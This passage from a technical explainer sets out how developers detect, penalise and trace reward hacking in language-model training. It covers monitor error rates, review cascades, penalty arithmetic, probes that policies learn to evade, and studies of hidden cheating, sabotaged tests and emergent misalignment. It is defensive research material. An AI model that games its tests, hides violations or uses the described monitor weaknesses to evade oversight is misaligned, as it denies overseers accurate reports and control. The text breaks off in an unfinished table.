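R is the ordinary reward, and γ sets how sharply it is reduced when the Auditor doubts that a response is genuine. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the reward model gave genuine responses an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score alone hardly distinguished them. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a typical genuine response would keep 0.89² = 79% of its reward and a typical exploit 0.21² = 4%. The gate began to suppress too many good responses when γ exceeded 2 for sycophancy and length, or 3 for code.

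The formula only makes sense for positive rewards. The same gate would raise the reward of an exploit that scored −4 to −0.18. Since an ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero, a developer would have to rescale them first.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's examples | Gated reward |
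|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summary | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Solutions that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

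The gate removed nearly all the sycophancy that ordinary PPO had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It removed much less of the test gaming, which was still nearly five times as common as before training. Retraining the reward model on the same examples helped less, which suggests that the gate itself contributed to the improvement.

When used as a monitor in the sycophancy test, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but Beigi and colleagues report 0.82 for sycophancy elsewhere. The two results must therefore come from different test sets, and the error rates probably come from the easier one.

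The evidence covers three kinds of hack that the researchers knew about beforehand, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length hacks fairly well and vice versa (AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from code hacks was weak (0.55 to 0.62). The method also requires access to the reward model's activations. It can miss faults that come from the labelers' comparisons, because a response that exploits the labelers' bias may look like the responses they preferred.

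### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 rollouts, and 1% are hacks. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate gives:

| | Hacks | Honest rollouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, or 14%, are real. The monitor's error rates are realistic, since the best judges in METR's tests caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a 5% false positive rate. If hacks made up 20% of rollouts, 80% of the same monitor's flags would be real. The share of false flags on a benchmark where half the examples are hacks is therefore a poor guide to the share in training.

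The developer normally knows the flag rate, f, but not the share of hacks, π. With recall r and false positive rate q, they are related by

f = π · r + (1 − π) · q

which rearranges to

π = (f − q) / (r − q)

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But the estimate depends on the small difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate, so a slight error in the latter can ruin it:

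| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of hacks |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 6.0% | −0.3%, which is impossible |

A test on 1,000 honest rollouts would measure a 5% false positive rate with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which covers the full range of values in the table. Estimating the share of hacks to within a quarter of a point would take about 50,000 honest rollouts, and the false positive rate could still change as the policy changed.

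Having people check a random sample of the flags is much more efficient. If they check 400 and find that 56 are real, then about 14% of the 5,750 flags, or 800, are hacks. Dividing by the 80% recall gives 1,000 hacks, or 1% of rollouts, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. This method doesn't require the false positive rate, but it does require an accurate figure for recall. If the true rate were 1% but the monitor caught only 30% of hacks, the same calculation would give an estimate of about 0.4%.

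Recall is harder to check because missed hacks are rare among the unflagged rollouts. In this example they make up one in 471, so someone who read 1,000 unflagged rollouts would expect to find about two.

### From a cheap scan to human review

Developers can save human effort by reviewing rollouts in stages. Suppose a scan that uses little compute flags 95% of the hacks and 20% of the honest rollouts in the same set of 100,000. It passes 950 hacks and 19,800 honest rollouts to a stronger judge, which flags 85% of those hacks and 3% of those honest rollouts. People then review about 1,400 rollouts, 58% of which are hacks. At five minutes per rollout, this takes about 117 hours, compared with 479 hours for the single monitor's 5,750 flags. Overall recall is still about 81%.

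The saving depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the judge tended to repeat the scan's mistakes, and flagged 15% of the honest rollouts that the scan had wrongly flagged instead of 3%, people would receive about 3,800 rollouts, and only 21% would be hacks.

The initial scan can use simple rules for known hacks, such as a change to a test file. In Kezendirane's study, two rules caught all 14 hacking attempts and flagged one of the 35 honest failures. These rules can't catch hacks that nobody has thought of, so the scan should also send some rollouts to the next stage for other reasons, such as an unusually high reward.

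Later stages can't recover a hack that the scan drops. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found that models sometimes hack and still fail the visible tests, so reviewing only rollouts that passed would miss those hacks. Jiang and colleagues initially reviewed only rollouts that passed the visible tests or changed them. After auditing the rest, they added 8,413 hacks, about a quarter of their final total. Developers should have people check a random sample of what each stage drops.

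Reward hacking is harder to detect in long transcripts. In HackBench, a collection of 169 hacked runs described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the typical run has 264 commands, and only one is a hack. A judge that checks each command separately, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per command, would flag about 23% of honest runs of that length.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such searches can become, although it looked for unauthorized access to outside systems, not reward hacking. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The AI agent it had used to find these transcripts missed others with internet access, including one that contained a further incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses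 and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

At that scale, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would send people 9,200 false alarms. A judge may also report no problems because it missed them. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most worrying incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer could therefore run the judge both with and without the model's reasoning.

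### Looking for unknown hacks

People can find new kinds of hack by reading randomly chosen rollouts, without seeing the monitor's scores. The chance that n rollouts include at least one example of a hack that affects a share p of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a reward hack, reviewers need to read about 300 randomly chosen rollouts if the hack affects 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. Sampling each kind of task separately helps, because a hack that is rare overall may be common on one kind of task. Reviewers also have to recognize the hack, which may require running the model's code or checking its factual claims.

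Even a limited review can help estimate how many problem runs other methods missed. METR had found about 170 unprompted runs with problem behaviors in MALT through keyword searches, unusual scores and other methods. It presumed that another 8,229 runs were benign, but its checks suggested that about 6% of those labels were wrong, which would be nearly 500 runs, more than it had already found.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs is more efficient if hacking earns more reward than honest work. In one analysis by Beigi and colleagues, 303 of the highest-scoring code responses were exploits and 2 were genuine. For sycophancy, 74 were exploits and 32 were genuine. To avoid reading hundreds of copies of the same trick, a developer can group similar outputs using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, and read a few from each group. Groups that have grown sharply since the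 start of training deserve the most attention. However, a new group, like InfoRM's outliers, may reflect a useful skill rather than a hack.

Wong and colleagues automated part of this work. A language model compared rollouts with control responses and listed unusual traits, such as code that prints "All tests passed!". After merging duplicates, the researchers scored every rollout for each trait. They used the list to find traits associated with a judge's mistakes, but a developer could also use it to look for traits associated with high reward.

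Another approach is to optimize a prompt against the reward and read the result. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrites the prompt to raise the score, and if a loophole exists, the prompt may come to describe it in plain words. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a monitor checked such prompts for descriptions of hacks. Across three tasks, 78% to 87% of the prompts it flagged caused hacking at least 40% of the time. But in one of these tasks, it also flagged 30 of 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking. Often, these prompts did contain an instruction to hack, but the model hadn't reliably followed it.

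Developers can also set tasks that have no honest solution, so that any success is suspicious. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), gives models tests that conflict with the written task, so a model that passes has broken the instructions. Anthropic has added a cybersecurity exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. A developer could also ask a chatbot for a biography of an invented person, and any confident answer would be fabricated.

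Planting "canaries", problems that are especially easy to hack, might also give early warning of reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 kinds of exploitable checker, built partly to test this idea.

Such tasks mostly show what a model does when honest work fails, and it may behave differently on tasks it can solve. They can also look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that automated tests for reward hacking could pass for real use only 4.6% of the time on average. Giving the testing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate to 32.8%. The added realism didn't significantly change how often the models hacked, but a model that recognizes a test could still behave better during it than in ordinary training.

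When a search finds a new hack, the developer can add a rule for it, describe it in the judge's prompt, and include examples in the probe's training data. The developer can then rescan stored rollouts with the updated monitors to see when the hack first appeared and how far it has spread.

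## What to do with flagged outputs during training

Once a monitor has flagged a rollout, the developer has to decide what happens to its reward. The options differ most in how they treat the hacks that the monitor misses. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, a successful hack earns the full 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiles. This is what a hack would earn there under each option, with a penalty of 3.0:

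| Option | Flagged hack | Missed hack |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tests so that the hack fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop flagged rollouts from training | No effect on the policy | 3.5 |
| Penalize flagged rollouts | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Change the training prompt so that it permits the hack | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave the reward alone and investigate | 3.5 | 3.5 |

According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), OpenAI keeps rollouts flagged by its misalignment monitors in the training data and leaves their rewards unchanged, because a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. Developers can still use the flags to find tasks that need repair.

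### Repairing the reward or the task

Repairing the grader is the only option in the table that also removes the reward for hacks that were not flagged. *EnvOpt* (2026), which presents a method for improving the tasks that AI agents train on, describes a task in which an agent had to archive certain files before deleting them, without changing anything else. A review found that the grader would pass a run that also made an extra, forbidden archive. The repaired grader compares the complete final file system with the expected one and allows only the authorized archive and delete operations.

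Some faults reward an agent for doing nothing. In another task from *EnvOpt*, the agent had to issue a permit, but it earned 0.2 without acting because the grader gave credit for a document that was there from the start. If all eight rollouts in a group earn the same 0.2, an algorithm that learns by comparing them has nothing to learn from.

After repairing the grader, the developer should run stored hacks and honest solutions through it to confirm that the hacks now fail and the honest solutions still pass.

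Hochberg points out that developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so over time repair may also favor cheating that monitors can't see. Repairing a faulty reward model takes new comparisons and another round of training, so the developer often needs a way to handle flagged rollouts in the meantime.

### Penalties in three hackable tasks

Wong and colleagues compared penalizing flagged outputs with dropping them on three tasks: programming, medical chat and writing biographies. In the medical task, each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The policy receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. In the biography task, the reward depends on the number of facts as well as on accuracy and quality, so inventing facts can raise the reward.

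The policy was Qwen3-4B, answering without written reasoning. The researchers trained it with GRPO, which scores each response relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Training ran for 400 steps (200 for biographies), and at each step the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 16 prompts. The researchers ran every setting with ten random seeds because hacking starts earlier in some runs than in others.

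The researchers first tried a fixed penalty whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and the other was an AI judge, Qwen3 235B. Most programming runs still ended either in hacking, defined as more hacks than correct solutions, or in a collapse in correct solutions. The policy trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did worse than a policy trained without the loophole.

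### Why random errors did less harm

The researchers also simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

The expected rewards help explain this. A monitor with 90% accuracy catches 90% of hacks, so with a penalty of 3.0, hacking earns

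0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The policy could solve about 35% of problems at the time when hacking usually took off. If its code always compiles and the monitor wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts, trying to solve the problem earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.10 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work therefore pays better. With a monitor that is only 70% accurate, hacking would earn 1.4 and honest work 0.65.

When a monitor's errors are random, no way of hacking earns an average reward above 0.8. A real monitor misses some kinds of hack more than others, and training reinforces the kinds that earn the most. As those become common, the monitor catches a smaller share of hacks. If honest work earns 1.25, hacking earns more on average once the monitor catches less than 75% of hacks.

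Accuracy before training was a poor predictor for the same reason, since it reflects the hacks in the validation data, not those the policy will write later. Four AI judges had about the same accuracy beforehand but performed differently during training. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which were not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. Keeping a second judge in reserve is therefore only a partial safeguard. Developers also need to keep estimating recall on recent rollouts and compare it with the level below which hacking increases the policy's expected reward.

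Training a probe on hacks from the same task helped a lot. Wong and colleagues took examples from the first three unmonitored runs and repeated those runs with the new probe as a monitor, and none of the repeated runs ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, although the policy still showed signs of learning to evade it. The researchers consider this approach too expensive for most large training runs because it requires a full run just to collect examples.

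### Penalty strength and dropping

A penalty can be too small to work even if the monitor never makes a mistake. A penalty of half the reward for passing the tests cuts a hack's reward by 1.5 points to 2.0, which is still more than the average of 1.55 for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success. In the experiments, small penalties and monitors with low recall failed to reduce hacking, and the policy could keep hacking without evading the monitor.

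Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but carried more risk. Wong and colleagues measured the size of the monitor's penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. A higher ratio correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, for probes, more weakly with increased evasion (0.24 in magnitude). In the most extreme setting, they doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the monitor's score, and the policy ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

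Dropping flagged rollouts gives the policy less opportunity to learn about the monitor. It also does less harm when the monitor is wrong, because the policy loses an honest example instead of learning to avoid it. This matters early in training, when hacks are rare and most flags may be false. The disadvantage is that dropping doesn't discourage hacking. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the push toward a behavior is proportional to how far its reward exceeds the average. With 90% recall and few hacks so far, the average push per hack is

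- without a monitor: 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95
- with dropping: 0.1 × (3.5 − 1.55) ≈ 0.2
- with a penalty: 0.8 − 1.25 = −0.45

Dropping flagged outputs slows the growth of hacking about tenfold here, while penalizing them makes hacking decline. In the programming experiments, dropping them kept the policy from adapting its activations to the probe, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With AI judges, dropping flagged outputs didn't help.

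### Stronger judges and easier tasks

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. The trained policy solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

Training on easier problems also helped. The policy initially solved 20% of the standard problem set and 49% of an easier one. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set. With so few runs, that difference could be chance, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set, a statistically significant delay. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps changed little.

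This is probably because an honest correct answer gets the same reward as a hack. GRPO measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, a rare successful hack is 2.0 standard deviations above average. If they succeed 49% of the time, it is only 1.0 above, so training reinforces the hack half as strongly.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other tasks. They set lower thresholds so that the monitors caught more hacks, replaced hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and dropped the rollouts that probes flagged instead of penalizing them. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a monitor.

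| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both medical results matched the rate of a policy trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss of performance. The judge also fully suppressed invented facts in biographies, mostly because of the lower threshold and the stronger model. The probe did poorly on biographies because it missed most of the hacks that emerged during training. Dropping flagged outputs and using easier problems made the probe's results slightly worse, so developers need to test these changes on their own task.

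These results are useful for preference rewards, since flattery and invented facts are common faults in chatbots. But the researchers knew which hack to expect in each task and studied only one small model. They also caution that monitoring doesn't replace careful design of the task.

### A monitor that still recognized known hacks

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, November 2026) reports much better results with a monitor in the reward. It uses a framework called representational effective theory (RET). An RET monitor condenses a model's activations up to the current token into a short list of numbers, called a macrostate, and learns to predict the next macrostate from the current one. In this study, one number in the list was also trained to indicate hacking.

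A monitor was prepared on GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked, using examples of hacking and honest work written by another model. When applied unchanged to 553 responses from a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the other 275.

Next, they added the monitor's scores to the reward and repeated the reinforcement learning. Suspicious tokens received a penalty of 4 points, and a response with at least 20 highly suspicious tokens lost its 4-point reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps with all three seeds, and the policies solved more new problems than policies trained without a monitor. When the researchers fed the original 553 responses through the trained policies, the monitor still flagged nearly all the hacks.

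This doesn't contradict Wong and colleagues, because the two tests used different text. The 553 responses came from the earlier hacking model, so flagging them shows that the monitor still recognizes known hacks when the new policy reads them. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy on what the policy was writing at the time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also checked new responses for hacking, but with rules that look for known exploits. In a separate experiment, they used the RET monitor to steer a model's activations as it wrote. In a further check, an AI judge found that the known exploits had disappeared but some hardcoded answers remained.

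Detecting hacks was also easier for the RET monitor because its training examples showed the exploits available in that task. It is therefore more comparable to Wong and colleagues' probe trained on hacks from the same task, which also worked well, than to their probe trained on other tasks. An ordinary linear probe built from the same examples as RET suppressed hacking about equally well during training, so the results support using relevant examples more than they support RET in particular.

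How the developer applies the monitor matters more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried adding the monitor's score directly to the training loss, so that each update adjusted the policy's weights to lower the score. The standard RET monitor kept hacking low for about 300 steps but eventually failed with all three seeds. By step 720, none of the four types of monitor used this way flagged any of the supplied hacks at its original threshold, even in runs where hacking had stayed low. Developers who want a monitor to stay useful should therefore avoid optimizing the policy's activations against it.

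### The incentive to commit undetected violations

Better monitors may not stop training from favoring safety violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule still earns more reward on average, training favors breaking it. The agent can then come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. Baum argues that training can favor motivated reasoning in a similar way, even if the reasoning itself is never scored. More training may then make a model less safe, because the model gets better at avoiding the monitor.

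Baum's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hochberg notes that the incident doesn't show that training against a monitor had taught the models to conceal anything.

The argument holds only if violations earn more than honest work. By Wong and colleagues' figures, violations don't earn more when a monitor with random errors is 90% accurate, but they do once recall falls below 75%. A developer can change this balance in several ways.

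One option is to make the penalty for a flagged output much larger than the loss of its reward. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that developers can do this because they set the scale of an agent's penalties. In their economic model, even rare audits deter violations if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

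Some training algorithms largely cancel out an increase in the penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward and the other one gets a penalty. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the penalized response is √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations below average, and the others are 0.26 above. Doubling the penalty changes neither number. *TAP* (2026), a study of agents doing real-world tasks, multiplied the penalties by 4 and by 8, but most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation. A larger penalty can still help when it changes which response ranks higher, for example by lowering the reward for hacking below the reward for not hacking.

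Penalties also deter less when honest work can't succeed. Hochberg models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way, or report that a task is impossible. Suppose success is worth 1, cheating costs 0.02, hiding it costs another 0.02, and the monitor catches 20% of hidden cheating. If the agent loses the reward when caught, hidden cheating earns

1 − 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.76

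Honest work on an impossible task gets no reward, so the monitor would have to catch more than 96% of hidden cheating to deter it. The developer could add a penalty for flagged outputs, but if the monitor flags 20% of hidden cheating and 5% of honest work, the penalty would have to exceed 0.76 / (0.20 − 0.05), or about 5 times the reward. If the monitor flagged hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty would be enough.

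If the agent can solve a task with effort worth 0.1, honest work earns 0.9 and is the better choice. If the agent thinks the task has a chance w of being impossible, honest work earns 0.9 × (1 − w), which falls below 0.76 when w is more than about 16%. Models also fail at many possible tasks, which lowers the reward for honest work further. This fits the finding that Qwen3-4B hacked less on easier problems.

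The developer can also reward honest reports that a task is impossible. Suppose a report earns 0.85, but the developer checks one report in eight and gives no reward for false ones. Reporting then earns more than hidden cheating when w is above about 16%. Below that, honest work earns the most, so hidden cheating is never the best option. If the developer checked half the reports instead, an unsure agent would be more likely to get nothing, and hidden cheating would earn the most for any w between 16% and 79%. These figures assume that the checks are always right and that the agent judges its chances accurately. Hochberg says that OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

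Baum's argument also requires that training finds the profitable violation, because a policy can't learn from a behavior it never tries. In Hochberg's model, hidden cheating that starts out very rare takes longer to spread, and in some simulated runs it never spread. Hacking can therefore appear to stop after a penalty and return later in a form that the monitor catches less often. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with an independent one that isn't used to train the model or choose between its versions. If only the training monitor's flags decline, the policy may be hiding the hacks. A decline in both is weaker evidence that hacking has stopped than it seems, because Wong and colleagues' judges that were not used in training lost accuracy too. Rerunning code against protected tests is a more independent check.

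Baum's argument therefore applies best to tasks where honest work rarely succeeds, hacks are available, and the monitor has consistent weaknesses. It doesn't show that every penalty will fail, but these conditions are common enough that developers should test for them.

### What can follow when hacks get through

Hacks that stay in training can affect more than the tasks where the model learned them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about reward hacks, either in prompts or through additional training on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about the hacks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that were vulnerable to these hacks and came from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

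When the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways that the training had never rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but that it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This fits Baum's point that a model may learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training.

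*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a larger experiment linked from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that researchers knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them and became willing to take seriously harmful actions in simulated tests when doing so could earn a higher score. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving earned nothing. Before this training, the model did not take unauthorized actions in the simulated cybersecurity tests.

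This pattern is close to what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that inference. A developer could easily miss it with ordinary behavior tests that don't offer a reward for misconduct.

Both experiments deliberately used hackable tasks, and in the first the researchers also told the model about the hacks. They show that a lot of successful hacking can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training or how much hacking it takes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tested whether versions of the open model Olmo 3 with more reinforcement learning sided more with their grader. The experiment taught each version what the grader and another authority, such as users or the law, preferred. An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning made a model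 favor the grader, but this effect didn't appear in Olmo 3. This was a small replication on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checks doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

### Changing the training prompt

Inoculation prompting aims to prevent this wider misbehavior without necessarily preventing the hack. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits or even requests hacking, and leaves it out when people use the model. When the prompt forbids a hack that the reward favors, training rewards the model for disobeying as well as for hacking. Permitting the hack makes the same code consistent with following instructions, so the model has less reason to learn that it should break rules in general.

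By contrast, the instructions in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's environment describe three loopholes and tell the model not to use them, but reinforcement learning made the model exploit them anyway. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether this led to other misbehavior.

MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the prompt during training to present hacking as acceptable. This removed the wider misalignment, although the model still learned to hack, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses the method in training Claude.

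The method is less effective against hacking itself. Earlier experiments tested it on the same programming loophole that Wong and colleagues studied, with three seeds per setting. It gave only modest protection once the researchers removed the instruction, results varied widely between runs, and the policy's programming performance suffered. Prompts that described the specific loophole worked less well than general ones. The policy also spends part of its training learning a trick instead of the intended skill.

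Unlike penalizing or dropping flagged rollouts, inoculation prompting doesn't require a monitor to identify individual hacks, so it can limit the harm from hacks that every monitor misses. Developers can combine it with repairs and with dropping flagged rollouts. Combining it with a penalty makes less sense, because the policy would lose reward for doing what its prompt allows.

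## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to the reward that caused it

Developers have to find a faulty reward before they can repair it. A model may train on many reward signals and datasets, and any of them could cause an odd habit in the finished model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail.

### From a complaint to a reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

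Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The mentions would have been spread more evenly if they had come from a general fashion for the word.

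The prompt alone might have explained this, since it asked for playful language. So OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring the creatures in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor them on each dataset, it would favor them in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. So the pattern is probably real, but we can learn little from a percentage of datasets about how strongly the reward pushed the policy toward goblins.

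### Why the habit spread and survived

The personality reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 1% of responses to 5%, mentions without it might rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a reward in one setting can change behaviour in others.

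Reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data made this worse. The next model learned the habit by imitating rewarded rollouts that contained the creatures, then produced more goblins, which the reward reinforced again. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

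OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, told the model to avoid mentioning these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

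Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in small models. They fine-tuned each model on responses containing "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. Habits usually spread less when the training prompt produced internal activations further from those of the model's default persona.

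By that rule, a habit learned under an unusual prompt like Nerdy should mostly stay confined to that prompt. But earlier training without a system prompt made later habits spread further. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under a system prompt. Sycophancy then differed by 7.4 percentage points between that prompt and the others, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. Fine-tuning on reused outputs could have had a similar effect at OpenAI, though nobody has tested this.

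Zhao and colleagues also reduced the spread of a habit to other prompts by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's responses under its default prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty preserves what the starting model already does, so it wouldn't help if that model already had the habit.

### A procedure for other behaviors

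The same steps work for other habits:

1. Define a feature that a program can count, such as mentions per 1,000 responses. For something like flattery, an AI labeler can score each response instead.
2. Count it separately by model version, task, language and personality setting to see where it is most common.
3. Under each reward signal, compare outputs for the same task with and without the feature.
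4. Search the fine-tuning data and the comparisons for the feature, and note which model wrote each example.
5. Remove the suspected cause, retrain, and count the feature again, both where the reward applied and elsewhere.

For an invented example of the third step, imagine a tutoring model that keeps comparing things to lighthouses. It trains on a style reward and a correctness reward. For each task, the developer averages the scores of rollouts with a lighthouse and of those without one:

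| Task | Style reward, with / without | Difference | Correctness reward, with / without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain tides | 7.4 / 6.6 | +0.8 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 |
| Summarize a contract | 6.1 / 5.6 | +0.5 | 0.8 / 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Debug a script | 5.9 / 6.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 / 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Plan a trip | 7.0 / 6.1 | +0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.5 | | 0 |

Explanations that mention lighthouses get a higher style reward on three of the four tasks, by half a point on average. The correctness reward shows no overall difference. Comparing within each task matters because lighthouses may come up mostly in easy explanations, which would score well anyway.

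A real audit needs far more than four tasks. Each extra reward the developer tests adds a chance of a false alarm, as each repeated check of a training run does. Once nearly every rollout mentions a lighthouse, few tasks have outputs both with and without the mention to compare, so the developer may need rollouts from earlier in training.

### From correlation to cause

The lighthouse rollouts may score well because they are more vivid. To check, the developer can replace the lighthouse with a plain phrase and rescore each response, as in the perturbation tests for reward models. If the style score falls by 0.4 on average, the lighthouse itself accounts for most of the half-point advantage.

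That would establish what the reward favors, but the policy could still have learned the habit from its fine-tuning data. Retraining with each suspected cause removed can tell these apart. Here are possible results, in lighthouse mentions per 1,000 responses:

| | Original fine-tuning data | Lighthouse examples removed |
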